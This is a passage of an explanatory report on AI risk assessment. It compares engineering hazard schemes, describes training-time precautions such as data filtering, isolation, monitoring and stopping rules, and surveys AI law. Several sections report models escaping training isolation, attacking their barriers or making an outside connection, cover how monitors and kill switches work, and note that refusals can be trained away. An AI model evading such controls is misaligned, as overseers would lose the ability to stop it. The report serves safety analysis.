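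The amendment is good evidence that a severity-only rule can be too blunt, since manufacturers got little credit under the old wording for a safeguard that worked. But the committee kept the assumption for deciding how much work the software needs, so a manufacturer still can't skip that work by arguing that a failure is unlikely. The invented team could likewise use severity to decide how thoroughly to study the weapon entry, and use numbers only to compare safeguards.

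### Defence: how much does the software control?

In *MIL-STD-882E*, engineers replace the probability with the degree of control that software has over hardware. They combine it with severity to get an index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work. Part of the table, with the definitions shortened, looks like this:

| Software's control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
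| Autonomous: it acts, and nobody can reliably step in before an accident | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Semi-autonomous: it acts, but independent safeguards have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Redundant: someone else must complete the command, and several independent safeguards exist | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Influential: it supplies information for an operator's decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 |

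At index 1, the developers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires no analysis or tests.

If the developers skip work that index 1 calls for, the programme manager has to record the software as a high risk. The manager must then pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk. Under this rule, a team can't report a low risk by not looking for problems. Only a more senior official can accept a high risk, and a representative of the users must formally agree first. AI companies have no equivalent representative for the public.

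The severity scale in MIL-STD-882E, like the UK toolkit's, stops too early, because its top category, "catastrophic", starts at one death or a loss of $10 million. The active version of the standard dates from September 2023. Programmes must assess hazards from AI and autonomous weapons in the same process, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*.

### Classifying a dosing adviser

Suppose a hospital uses the invented company's model to recommend insulin doses. An overdose can kill, so the severity is the highest in both schemes. The classification then depends on what surrounds the model:

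| Arrangement | IEC 62304 since 2015 | *MIL-STD-882E* |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser sets the pump, with no other check | Class C | Autonomous, index 1 |
| A nurse approves each dose but has nothing to compare it with | Class C | Semi-autonomous, index 1 |
| A nurse, a separate pharmacy program and a dose limit in the pump all check it | B or A, if the checks leave only minor harm or an acceptable risk | Redundant, index 2 |

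Classifying the nurse-only arrangement takes some judgement because the military definitions were not written for hospitals. The stricter category fits better because a nurse with no other information is hardly an independent safeguard. MedDeviceGuide's *IEC 62304 Medical Device Software Lifecycle* also lists software that controls drug doses as an example of class C, and explains that manufacturers set the class after considering safeguards outside the software.

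The two schemes differ most when the safeguards are good. A strict limit in the pump could lower the adviser to class A. Under the military scheme, software that can influence a deadly outcome never gets an index above 3, so its developers must analyse at least its requirements and architecture. That minimum is useful if the safeguards turn out to be weaker than expected.

The classification can also change while the software stays the same. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) examines a program that warns doctors about possible sepsis in premature babies. Doctors make the final decision, but if a hospital requires them to use the warnings, the program in effect controls part of their work. A dosing adviser could become semi-autonomous in the same way if the hospital's management issued a memo requiring doctors to use it.

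### Aviation: the level follows the worst effect

Under DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, engineers assign each program a level from A to E according to the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. They do not give software a share of aviation's one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failures. Level A covers failures that could cause a crash and has 71 objectives. Level D, for minor effects, has 26, and level E has none. At level A, tests must show that each condition in every decision in the code can change that decision's outcome on its own.

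If the severity judgement is wrong, the level assigned to the software will be wrong too. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds. In 2018 and 2019, two crews could not regain control after the sensor gave false readings, and 346 people died. The software did what its specification required, so checking the code against that specification more thoroughly would not have helped.

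The invented team could make the same mistake by rating the weapon entry as moderate because it assumes its filters will catch dangerous requests. It should rate the severity as if the filters failed, and then assess the filters separately.

### Nuclear power: fixed accidents and simple technology

Designers of nuclear plants work from a list of accidents that the plant must survive, known as its design basis. For example, they assume that the largest cooling pipe suddenly breaks and that a safety component fails at the worst moment, then calculate whether the fuel stays within fixed limits, such as a maximum temperature. Probabilities may influence which accidents go on the list, but the plant must pass the calculation for every listed accident, however unlikely.

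The method's weakness is that the list can leave out what actually happens. The Fukushima Daiichi plant was prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the one that struck in 2011 was more than twice as high. An AI team could similarly require its model to withstand a fixed set of attacks, but passing would show little about other attacks.

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) classify an AI system by how much its failure would matter and how autonomously it operates. The hardest case is a system whose failure could seriously affect safety and whose output nobody can check in time. In that case, either the AI has to work properly or more robust systems have to limit the damage when it doesn't.

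The regulators recommend the simplest technology that will do the job, because engineers can understand more of the ways it might fail. They also want several independent layers of defence. They write that in some applications the consequences of a failure may be so severe that it would be "very challenging to justify" using AI at all. In others, AI may reduce the overall danger, for example by handling radioactive material so workers don't have to.

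The regulators use one example to warn against classifying systems too quickly. An AI system analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbines and finds work that the operator could cut. Less maintenance could make the turbines trip more often, which would shut down the reactor more often and strain its safety systems. This risk is easy to miss because the turbines are not part of the reactor. The paper is a statement of principles, and the regulators stress that it creates no requirements.

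### Chemicals: what you don't have can't leak

The chemical industry has the clearest case for removing a hazard instead of guarding against it. In 1984, a tank of methyl isocyanate leaked at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The tank's cooling system was switched off, and the flare meant to burn off escaping gas was out of service. The chemical was only an intermediate in making the pesticide, so the factory did not need to store tonnes of it.

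In the 1970s, the British engineer Trevor Kletz argued that "what you don't have, can't leak". He championed inherently safer design, in which engineers try to use less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, use it under milder conditions, or simplify the process so that there are fewer ways to make a mistake. None of these measures requires estimating how likely a leak is.

*MIL-STD-882E* puts safeguards in a similar order. Engineers should first try to remove the hazard by choosing a different design. If they can't, they should change the design to reduce the risk, then add protective devices, then warning devices, and finally signs, procedures and training. They may record a hazard as eliminated only when it is no longer present. For hazards that could kill, they should avoid relying on signs, procedures and training alone.

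For the hypothetical team, leaving out the dangerous documents is close to removing the hazard, although the model might still work out some of their contents from other material. A check on users' uploads is like a protective device, and terms of use that forbid weapons research are like a warning sign.

Substitution can also create a new hazard. Refrigerator makers adopted CFCs around 1930 because, unlike ammonia, they were neither toxic nor flammable. This was inherently safer design by the standards of the time, but CFCs were later found to damage the ozone layer. A team that removes an ability from its model should therefore ask what its customers will use instead. Drug researchers, for example, might turn to a rival's model with fewer safeguards.

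### STPA: looking for unsafe control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way to find hazards without using probabilities. The American engineer Nancy Leveson developed it from the idea that accidents often happen because a system fails to keep its parts under control, even when no part has broken. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, explain how to use it on real projects. *RL-STPA* (2026) describes it as a worst-case method, which suits high-hazard risks. It has four main steps, shown here for the dosing adviser:

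1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss is a patient's death, and the hazard is too much insulin in the blood.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each process and what information comes back. The adviser instructs the pump, a sensor reports the patient's blood sugar, and a nurse can override both.
3. Find the control actions that would be unsafe. An action can be unsafe because it is missing, because it happens at all, because it comes too early or too late, or because it lasts too long or stops too soon. Here, the adviser orders a full dose after the patient has skipped lunch.
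4. Work out how that could happen. The nurse records the skipped lunch, but the record reaches the adviser an hour late.

In this story every part works as designed, so a list of component failures would not include it. The analysts turn the story into a requirement, for example, that the adviser must not order a mealtime dose without a recent meal record. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024) fits STPA into the *MIL-STD-882E* process, so a military contractor could use the two together.

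Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a typical frontier AI company. They reconstructed the company from public documents and assumed that its staff use AI agents to write code. They studied the danger that people could no longer check, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. They rejected probability models because there is no agreed way to break such an event into steps, no catastrophe of this kind has happened, and tests of how AI models tend to behave are too immature.

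The company in the study already had monitoring, human code review and restrictions on what agents could do. STPA still revealed ways these safeguards could fail, several involving delays that a team would miss if it only checked whether it had an off switch. For example, the safety staff might shut down an agent only after it had done harm, because the warning was waiting in a queue or the company's approval procedure was too slow.

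Using the companion methods, Carlucci and colleagues also examined the organisation. They found that the published frameworks give someone authority to expand a model's use but give no one matching authority to restrict it. They also described how safeguards could lose their effect without breaking. For instance, if the company upgrades its model overnight, the monitoring may still be tuned to the old one.

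These hazards are hypotheses, since Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of them exists at a real company. They acknowledge that other analysts could draw a different control structure and find different hazards. Language models also suggested some of the scenarios, which may have skewed the selection. The researchers deliberately did not rank the results, because scores based only on public information would look more precise than they were. A company using the method would therefore still have to choose where to begin, and could start with the hazards whose harm would be hardest to reverse.

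### What carries over to general-purpose models

All these schemes work best when people know what the software is for. Analysts can say what happens if the dosing adviser fails because they know it involves a patient, a pump and a nurse. But the model behind it may also answer questions about refunds and help students with chemistry. If the model's developer assumes the worst use for every customer, everything falls in class C, so the classes no longer distinguish anything. Leaving the classification to customers means that nobody classifies the uses they haven't declared.

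Rismani and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied STPA to image generators. They couldn't tell which hazards anyone could control when the boundary was as vague as "use of the demo", so they narrowed the analysis to making and sharing one product, a storyboard for a video. This worked for the storyboard, but nobody can repeat it for every use of a general-purpose model. They also found that new abilities can outpace safeguards when developers retrain or update a model, which traditional STPA seldom covers because it assumes fixed abilities.

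The scheme fits deliberate misuse even less well. *MIL-STD-882E* defines an accident as an event that causes *unintentional* harm, and it rates software by its control over hardware. If a model explained to an attacker how to make a pathogen, it would control no hardware, and the deaths would be intentional. Taken literally, the scheme would put the model under "no safety impact" and require no safety work. The team would have to measure something more relevant, such as how much the model adds to what an attacker could do without it.

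The required work doesn't fully apply to language models either. Checking code against requirements makes sense when programmers wrote the code to meet them. A language model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, and the code that runs them is short and does much the same calculations whether the model is explaining a recipe or a nerve agent. Engineers could test all of that code and learn almost nothing about what the model can explain.

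The rule that severity sets the amount of work would also suit AI development. Under it, the invented team would have to study the weapon entry as thoroughly as it could, even though it scored the risk at 5. The team could also adopt the military rule on unfinished work and count a missing biology test as a high risk until someone ran it. To apply these rules, it would need a severity scale that extends well beyond one death, and someone above the project's manager to decide whether to accept the risk.

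The medical rule on outside safeguards also applies here, but only while no one can run the model without them. On the company's own servers, account checks and upload filters restrict an attacker's access to the model. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without these safeguards, so the team would have to ignore them when classifying it. The team could still count changes to the model itself, but further training can undo some of those.

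## What precautions can a team take before and during training?

Only changes to the model itself can still work as safeguards after the weights are published, and they tend to be harder to undo if the team starts on them before training.

Waiting for the final tests is also risky because the model already exists by then. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from a European think tank, points out that a company can decide not to release a dangerous model and still have it stolen or release it by accident, as happened with Meta's LLaMA model. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

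### Deciding what to build

A model's purpose determines which skills the team trains for, which data it collects and who gets access. The invented team wants one model for both shops and drug researchers. It could instead build a general model without special biology skills, and a separate one for researchers whose identity and work it has checked. OpenAI already offers the strong abilities of its life-sciences model, Rosalind, only to people who pass a review, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

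If a company trains a general model and a separate one for vetted customers, it has to pay for the extra training and for staff to do the vetting, and some honest researchers will fail the review or not bother with it. The general model can also learn biology from ordinary text, so narrowing its purpose achieves little unless the team also changes the training data. There is hardly any public evidence on how much using two models reduces misuse.

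A narrow purpose makes it easier to show that a system is safe. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that at the start of development, safety engineers draw a boundary around the system they are responsible for and specify the conditions in which people will use it. They miss risks if they draw the boundary too tightly, and have to answer for things they can't control if they draw it too widely. A refund chatbot has a fairly clear boundary, but a model that anyone can use for anything does not. Long adds that ordinary safety assessments, like the military standard, usually leave out deliberate misuse.

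The team can also build the same product in a less hazardous form. It can keep the weights on its own servers, and it can give the refund chatbot access to the shop's orders without letting it browse the internet or run code. These choices are easy to make at the concept stage, when no customer depends on the features yet.

Not building the model is the surest precaution, because a model that doesn't exist can't cause harm, just as a chemical plant can't leak a substance it doesn't have. CFG wants governments to define which systems are too risky to develop and to require safety guarantees before development begins. A team that doesn't build the model gives up its benefits, and a competitor may build something similar anyway. But the team can reverse its decision at any time, so delaying is a reasonable starting point while it trains small trial models.

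### Leaving dangerous material out of the data

Language models learn most of their facts in pretraining, the long first part of training, when they learn to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Removing the documents on a dangerous subject gives the model less chance to learn it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works and how hard it is to undo.

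They trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and was trained on 550 billion tokens (pieces of words). One model learned from the full collection and the others from filtered versions. The filter first searched for terms typical of dangerous biology. About 92% of the documents passed this stage and went straight into the training data. In the strictest version, the researchers dropped the rest. In a milder version, they used a small language model to review the flagged documents for the last phase of training and put back those it classified as harmless. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 chips and used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

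The researchers tested the models on harmless facts that tend to go with dangerous knowledge, using questions from a public multiple-choice test. They did not test whether the models could help to make a weapon. The public test is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, against 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives.

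On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models substantially resisted this, whereas other researchers had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. Further training on harmless encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly wore away a safeguard that O'Brien's team had added after training.

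The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. But the researchers left virology and medical genomics out of the general tests because these subjects overlap with the material they were trying to remove. This makes the results less reassuring for the invented team, because drug researchers are likely to want help with those subjects.

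The team could repeat the experiment with its own trial models. Suppose the model trained on all the documents answers 50% of the questions correctly, the model trained on the filtered documents answers 30%, and guessing gets 25%. Filtering has then removed 20 of the 25 percentage points that the first model scored above guessing, or 80%. If the team had set 80% as the minimum before seeing the results, it could go on to the next step.

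A good result from a small model may not hold for a large one. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the unfiltered one got half of the original questions right. A frontier model might infer the missing facts from textbooks left in its training data. The team's attempts to restore the knowledge took about 17 hours on two chips, which is weak evidence about what a well-funded group could do.

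The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a request. Circuit breaking, which developers apply after training to scramble a model's processing of harmful material, reduced this problem. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking did best overall, but none of the defences withstood the strongest combination of attacks.

The same weakness can be useful if the company keeps the weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could connect a filtered model to a library of sensitive papers for trusted users only. This would give drug researchers much of the missing knowledge without giving it to other customers.

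They also tried training models on false information about the dangerous subjects, hoping to protect them further. This did not clearly improve on exclusion alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

Exclusion suits knowledge that comes from a recognisable set of documents. It would be much harder to use against cyberattacks, because finding a flaw in a program takes nearly the same skill whether someone wants to fix it or exploit it.

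Biological models learn from genetic sequences instead of text. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model with published weights, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. As they intended, the model performed poorly on those viruses. Later research found that the protection is only partial once other people can modify the model. The exclusion also makes Evo 2 less useful to scientists who work on vaccines against those viruses. The results for language models may therefore not apply to biological ones.

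By 2025, several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the filters on commercial models work as well as the one in the experiment.

### Small runs first, with tests along the way

Before the large training run, the team can train smaller versions with the same data and methods and test each one before it pays for the next. If a small version already helps with a difficult step towards a weapon, the team finds out after spending only a small part of its budget. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company took this precaution in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller ones to study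 the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards it for good results.

Small runs can't reveal an ability that appears only in large models, so tests have to continue during the large run. OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, called for tests of dangerous abilities at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* supports such short intervals because a dangerous ability might conceivably emerge over a threefold increase in computing power or less. It cites models' ability to learn from examples within a request, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase.

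Testing at every doubling still leaves a long gap at the end. In a 100-day run that uses the same computing power every day, the team would test on days 25, 50 and 100, so half of the training would take place between the last two tests. The team could close the gap by running cheap automatic tests every week and keeping the full tests, which involve extra training to bring out hidden abilities, for the doublings. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, also starts with preliminary, low-cost tests.

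The gap between tests also affects where the team should set its limit. Suppose a model's score on a biology test rises by 10 points with each doubling, and the team considers a score of 60 dangerous. If the limit is 60, a model that scores 59 may continue training and could reach 69 before the next test. A limit of 50 leaves room for one more doubling, but not for a sudden jump.

Testing during training is common practice, but a clean result is as inconclusive here as at any other stage.

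### Isolation from the internet

During reinforcement learning, a model may run code and use tools a huge number of times without anyone watching each step, often before its safety training is finished. It could therefore do harm from inside the company before anyone outside has used it. The invented team's register has no entry for this risk, so the team should add one.

Isolation means running this work where the model can't reach the internet or other systems. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI uses a sandbox to limit what the model may do, a virtual machine to separate its work from the computer underneath, and a network boundary to cut the whole group of computers off from the internet. With three layers, one failure should not be enough to let a model out.

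There is more evidence that models in training need to be isolated than that isolation works. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that the company used its strongest models to attack its own barriers and that they found weaknesses in several places. This let the company repair the weaknesses before it resumed training. Models have also got past isolation during actual training. Both findings are reasons not to rely on isolation without monitoring.

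OpenAI described a monitoring system in August in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and the staff on call can't rule it out within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored model. It also says that tightening isolation caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

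Isolation does not reduce the weapon hazard after release, because customers use the model outside the isolated environment. It also keeps the team from observing how the model behaves with real internet access.

### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model without the company's account checks or monitoring, and can try to remove its refusals. To prevent theft, developers usually encrypt the weights, limit which people and machines can reach them, and restrict how much data can leave the servers. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) recommends strong security around weights so that reckless actors can't steal and use unsafe systems.

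Security against theft needs to be in place before the large training run produces anything dangerous, which may be long before release. Nobody can retrieve stolen copies, so improving security after a theft protects only future models.

Evidence for these measures comes mostly from ordinary computer security. A company can show that its defences stop known attacks, but not that they would stop a determined state. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an essay for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Westover (2026) thinks that security at AI companies is currently poor. Westover also warns that thieves may instead take the training methods, which would help them build a similar model without the weights. If the company intends to publish the weights anyway, protecting them only gives the team more time to test.

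### Conditions for stopping

A team can write down a stopping condition before the training run starts, because after months of training, with customers waiting, everyone involved has a motive to explain away a bad test result. A useful condition specifies the test, the limit and the person who can stop the run.

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI would continue to develop a model only if its risk, with safeguards in place, was "high" or lower on a scale that ended at "critical". The 2025 version, *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a critical capability threshold, even if the company has no plans to release it. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach a critical threshold, for its ability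 to find and exploit unknown security flaws.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that the risk of releasing a system for use in a particular setting is acceptable. OpenAI applies the idea earlier, to the decision to continue training.

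卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the procedure in these guidelines:

1. The training team explains how it will train the model to behave as intended, isolate it and monitor it.
2. A colleague from outside the training team writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
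4. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time during training, the run pauses automatically.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company immediately activates its plan for pausing all the affected runs.

The individual veto is better than a majority vote. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, independently of the others. At least one will notice it 87.5% of the time, but a majority will notice it only 50% of the time. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because the reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company. The automatic pause is harder to put off because it does not depend on anyone's judgement at the time.

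OpenAI was still introducing these rules when it published them and expected to change them. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

Westover criticises a related scheme, in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy and halt development if it cannot. One objection is that the scheme may act too late, which OpenAI's guidelines partly address by applying during training. Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. The decision would then depend on loose judgements made under commercial pressure, and dangerous work could continue with official approval. This objection applies even more strongly to OpenAI's guidelines, because the company's own executives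 hold the veto.

Westover would prefer limits that can be set before the science of risk assessment improves, such as a legal cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. The invented team can set a few such limits for itself. For example, a rule against training on the most dangerous documents doesn't require anyone to judge a complicated argument, so the team could keep the safety case for questions that no simple rule can settle.

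### Safeguards from research to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out which safeguards the company relies on at each stage. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review covers the safeguards as well as the model. 日本時事新聞 summarises the stages as follows:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
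| Research | Training, tests and research in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff use it for everyday work, outside the isolated environment | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| Release | Individuals and organisations use it | Alignment, filters and investigation of misuse |

Alignment here means training the model to behave as its developers intend. OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it isolates the model first. Moving the model to internal use is a large step because it can then reach the internet, staff messages and the company's source code. Before that step, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to evade restrictions and how easily people can monitor it.

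In November, OpenAI also introduced Control Room, a tool that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The switch is in the shared system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no off switch. If Control Room fails during frontier research, the models' output stops too.

Even with a fast switch, somebody has to decide to use it. When a model in training made a limited connection to the outside in September 2026, the monitors detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. If most of that time was spent working out what had happened, a 35-second switch would have saved little of it. The team should therefore also set a time limit for the decision, after which the run stops by default.

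### Early measures and later ones

GovAI's August 2026 survey, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, covers five practices. Two change the model itself: filtering the data before training, and applying techniques after training, such as teaching the model to refuse. Monitoring and access control apply while the model is in use. The fifth practice, testing before release, helps developers decide whether and how to release the model.

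Of these five, data filtering has the clearest experiment behind it, because O'Brien and colleagues compared otherwise identical models. Researchers have also run many experiments on techniques applied after training, often finding that further training easily undoes them. Monitoring and access control are common, but much of what the public knows about their effectiveness comes from the companies that use them. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, an earlier overview for GovAI, Clifford judged that no available method was wholly reliable.

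The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that all its member companies have set out safeguards in their published frameworks. This shows that developers agree on what to try, but it isn't evidence that the safeguards work. Another Forum report describes early attempts by some developers and outside researchers to use safeguard tests to estimate the risk that remains.

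Training a model to refuse harmful requests has some advantages over data exclusion. The model can still help a student with ordinary virology while turning down someone who asks for a weapon. If the team finds that the model refuses too much or too little, it can correct this without repeating pretraining. But the knowledge is still in the model, and once the weights are public, other people can train the refusals away. CFG cites an estimate that this could cost as little as $200.

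Usage monitoring also leaves the model's beneficial knowledge in place, and it lets investigators connect suspicious requests from several accounts. It doesn't work when people run the model on their own machines. Even on the company's servers, it may alert the team only after an attacker has received some help.

Data exclusion remains more effective than refusals after the weights are published, but it also takes knowledge away from honest users, and the team can't fully restore that knowledge without more training. If the hypothetical team plans to publish the weights, it should exclude more and accept that the model will be less useful to drug researchers. If it keeps the weights on its servers, it can exclude only the most dangerous documents and use refusals, monitoring and vetted access for material with many legitimate uses.

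| Measure | Latest useful stage | Evidence | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower purpose or separate models | Concept | Argument and company practice | The team can widen the purpose later |
| Not building | Concept, or before the large run | Certain for this model, but rivals may build their own | Fully reversible |
| Data exclusion | Before pretraining | Controlled experiment on small language models; only partial protection in Evo 2 | Costly for the team to reverse; survives publication better than refusals |
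| Small runs and tests at set points | Before and during the large run | Common practice, but tests can miss abilities | The team can change the schedule at any time |
| Isolation | Before the model can run code or use tools | Company accounts, including failures | Ends when internal use begins |
| Weight security | Before the weights become dangerous | Mostly from ordinary computer security | Theft and publication are permanent |
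| Stopping conditions and safety cases | Before the run they apply to | Established in other industries, new in AI training | Managers can drop them unless outsiders enforce them |
| Refusals | Before release | Many experiments, which show that further training can remove them | The team can adjust them; others can remove them from published weights |
| Usage monitoring | Before internal use | Mostly company accounts | The team can adjust it; it ends for copies that others run |

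## What do laws and standards require of development teams?

Laws now require some of these precautions, mainly from developers of the largest models. Most of these laws oblige a company to assess severe risks, write down how it will handle them, and keep to what it has written. Very few rule out building a particular model. The table shows the position in December 2026:

| Instrument | Whom it covers | When its duties begin | Does it call for a probability? | What happens if nobody can give one |
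|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | During design, but not before December 2027 | Yes | The article has no rule for this |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | During training; in force | Yes, but a rating in words is enough | The developer adds a safety margin |
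| California, SB 53 | Developers of very large models | Before release and during internal use; in force | No | The developer follows its own published framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same developers | As in California, but from January 2027 | No | As in California |
| US NIST framework | Anyone who chooses to use it | At the planning stage | Yes, but a rating in words is enough | Developers should not assume that the risk is low |
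| China, Framework 3.0 | Nobody directly, though regulators can measure companies against it | During research and development | Not for grading a risk | The grade depends on other features |
| China, ethics review | Organisations doing ethically sensitive AI research | Before the project | No | A committee weighs risks against benefits |

### Europe: high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act treats two entries in the invented register differently. If a company builds a job-screening tool on the team's model and sells it to employers, that company is the provider of a "high-risk system" and must follow Article 9. Help with a biological weapon comes under Article 55, which applies to the model itself.

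Article 9 of the EU AI Act legally requires providers to identify, assess and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, much as they would with a risk register. They must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and reduce the risks as far as is technically feasible. Before selling a system, they must also test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they chose in advance. The process starts early and continues throughout the system's life. But the article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so it does little about hazards that have no technical remedy.

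These duties were set to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them, partly because the supporting standards were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The standard for Article 9, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) (prEN 18228), is still a draft. European standards bodies sent it out for comment in May, and the comment period for the German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), ended on 11 November. A companion standard on quality management, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is further along, and its approval vote ended in June.

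The draft uses the Act's definition of risk. It requires providers to set objective criteria for how much risk is acceptable, but lets them choose the level. The draft covers a system from conception to retirement, including reasonably foreseeable intentional misuse, which the American military standard leaves out. A team that followed the draft would still be doing the routine, though more carefully than most.

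In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that urgent AI standards could skip the final vote if the comment round went well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they then hold comments on such a draft for the next version. If prEN 18228 takes this route, its first edition will have the draft's faults.

### Europe: general-purpose models

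Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could cause harm on a large scale across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer can estimate the number with a rule of thumb:

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the result is 9 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold. With 200 billion parameters and the same number of tokens, it is 1.8 × 10²⁵, and the duties apply. The invented team can do this calculation at the concept stage, and it has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold.

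This trigger applies whether or not anyone has shown that harm is likely. It uses size as a very rough measure of hazard potential, since a small model trained on hazardous biological data could be more dangerous than a large one trained on novels. The Commission can add smaller models to the group, but only if it knows about them.

Providers in the group must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

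The details are in the safety and security chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, and Meta refused. Companies that follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with Article 55, while others have to show this another way. The chapter always requires signatories to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The weapon entry would therefore get a full assessment even if the team had ranked it last in its register.

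For each risk, the signatory does the following:

1. It describes scenarios, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number, a word such as "moderate", or a position in a risk matrix.
2. It defines tiers of risk in terms of what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.
3. It decides in advance which tiers are acceptable and adds a safety margin. The margin allows for tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, for abilities that improve later, and for safeguards that people get around.
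4. It goes on with development, release or use only if it has judged the risk acceptable.

The team left a margin of this kind when it set its limit at 50 on a biology test and considered 60 dangerous. The Code doesn't specify how wide a margin should be. During training, signatories run lighter tests at points they have set in advance, for example by time or amount of computing used, and they do the full assessment before release. Filtering the training data is one of the safeguards they can choose.

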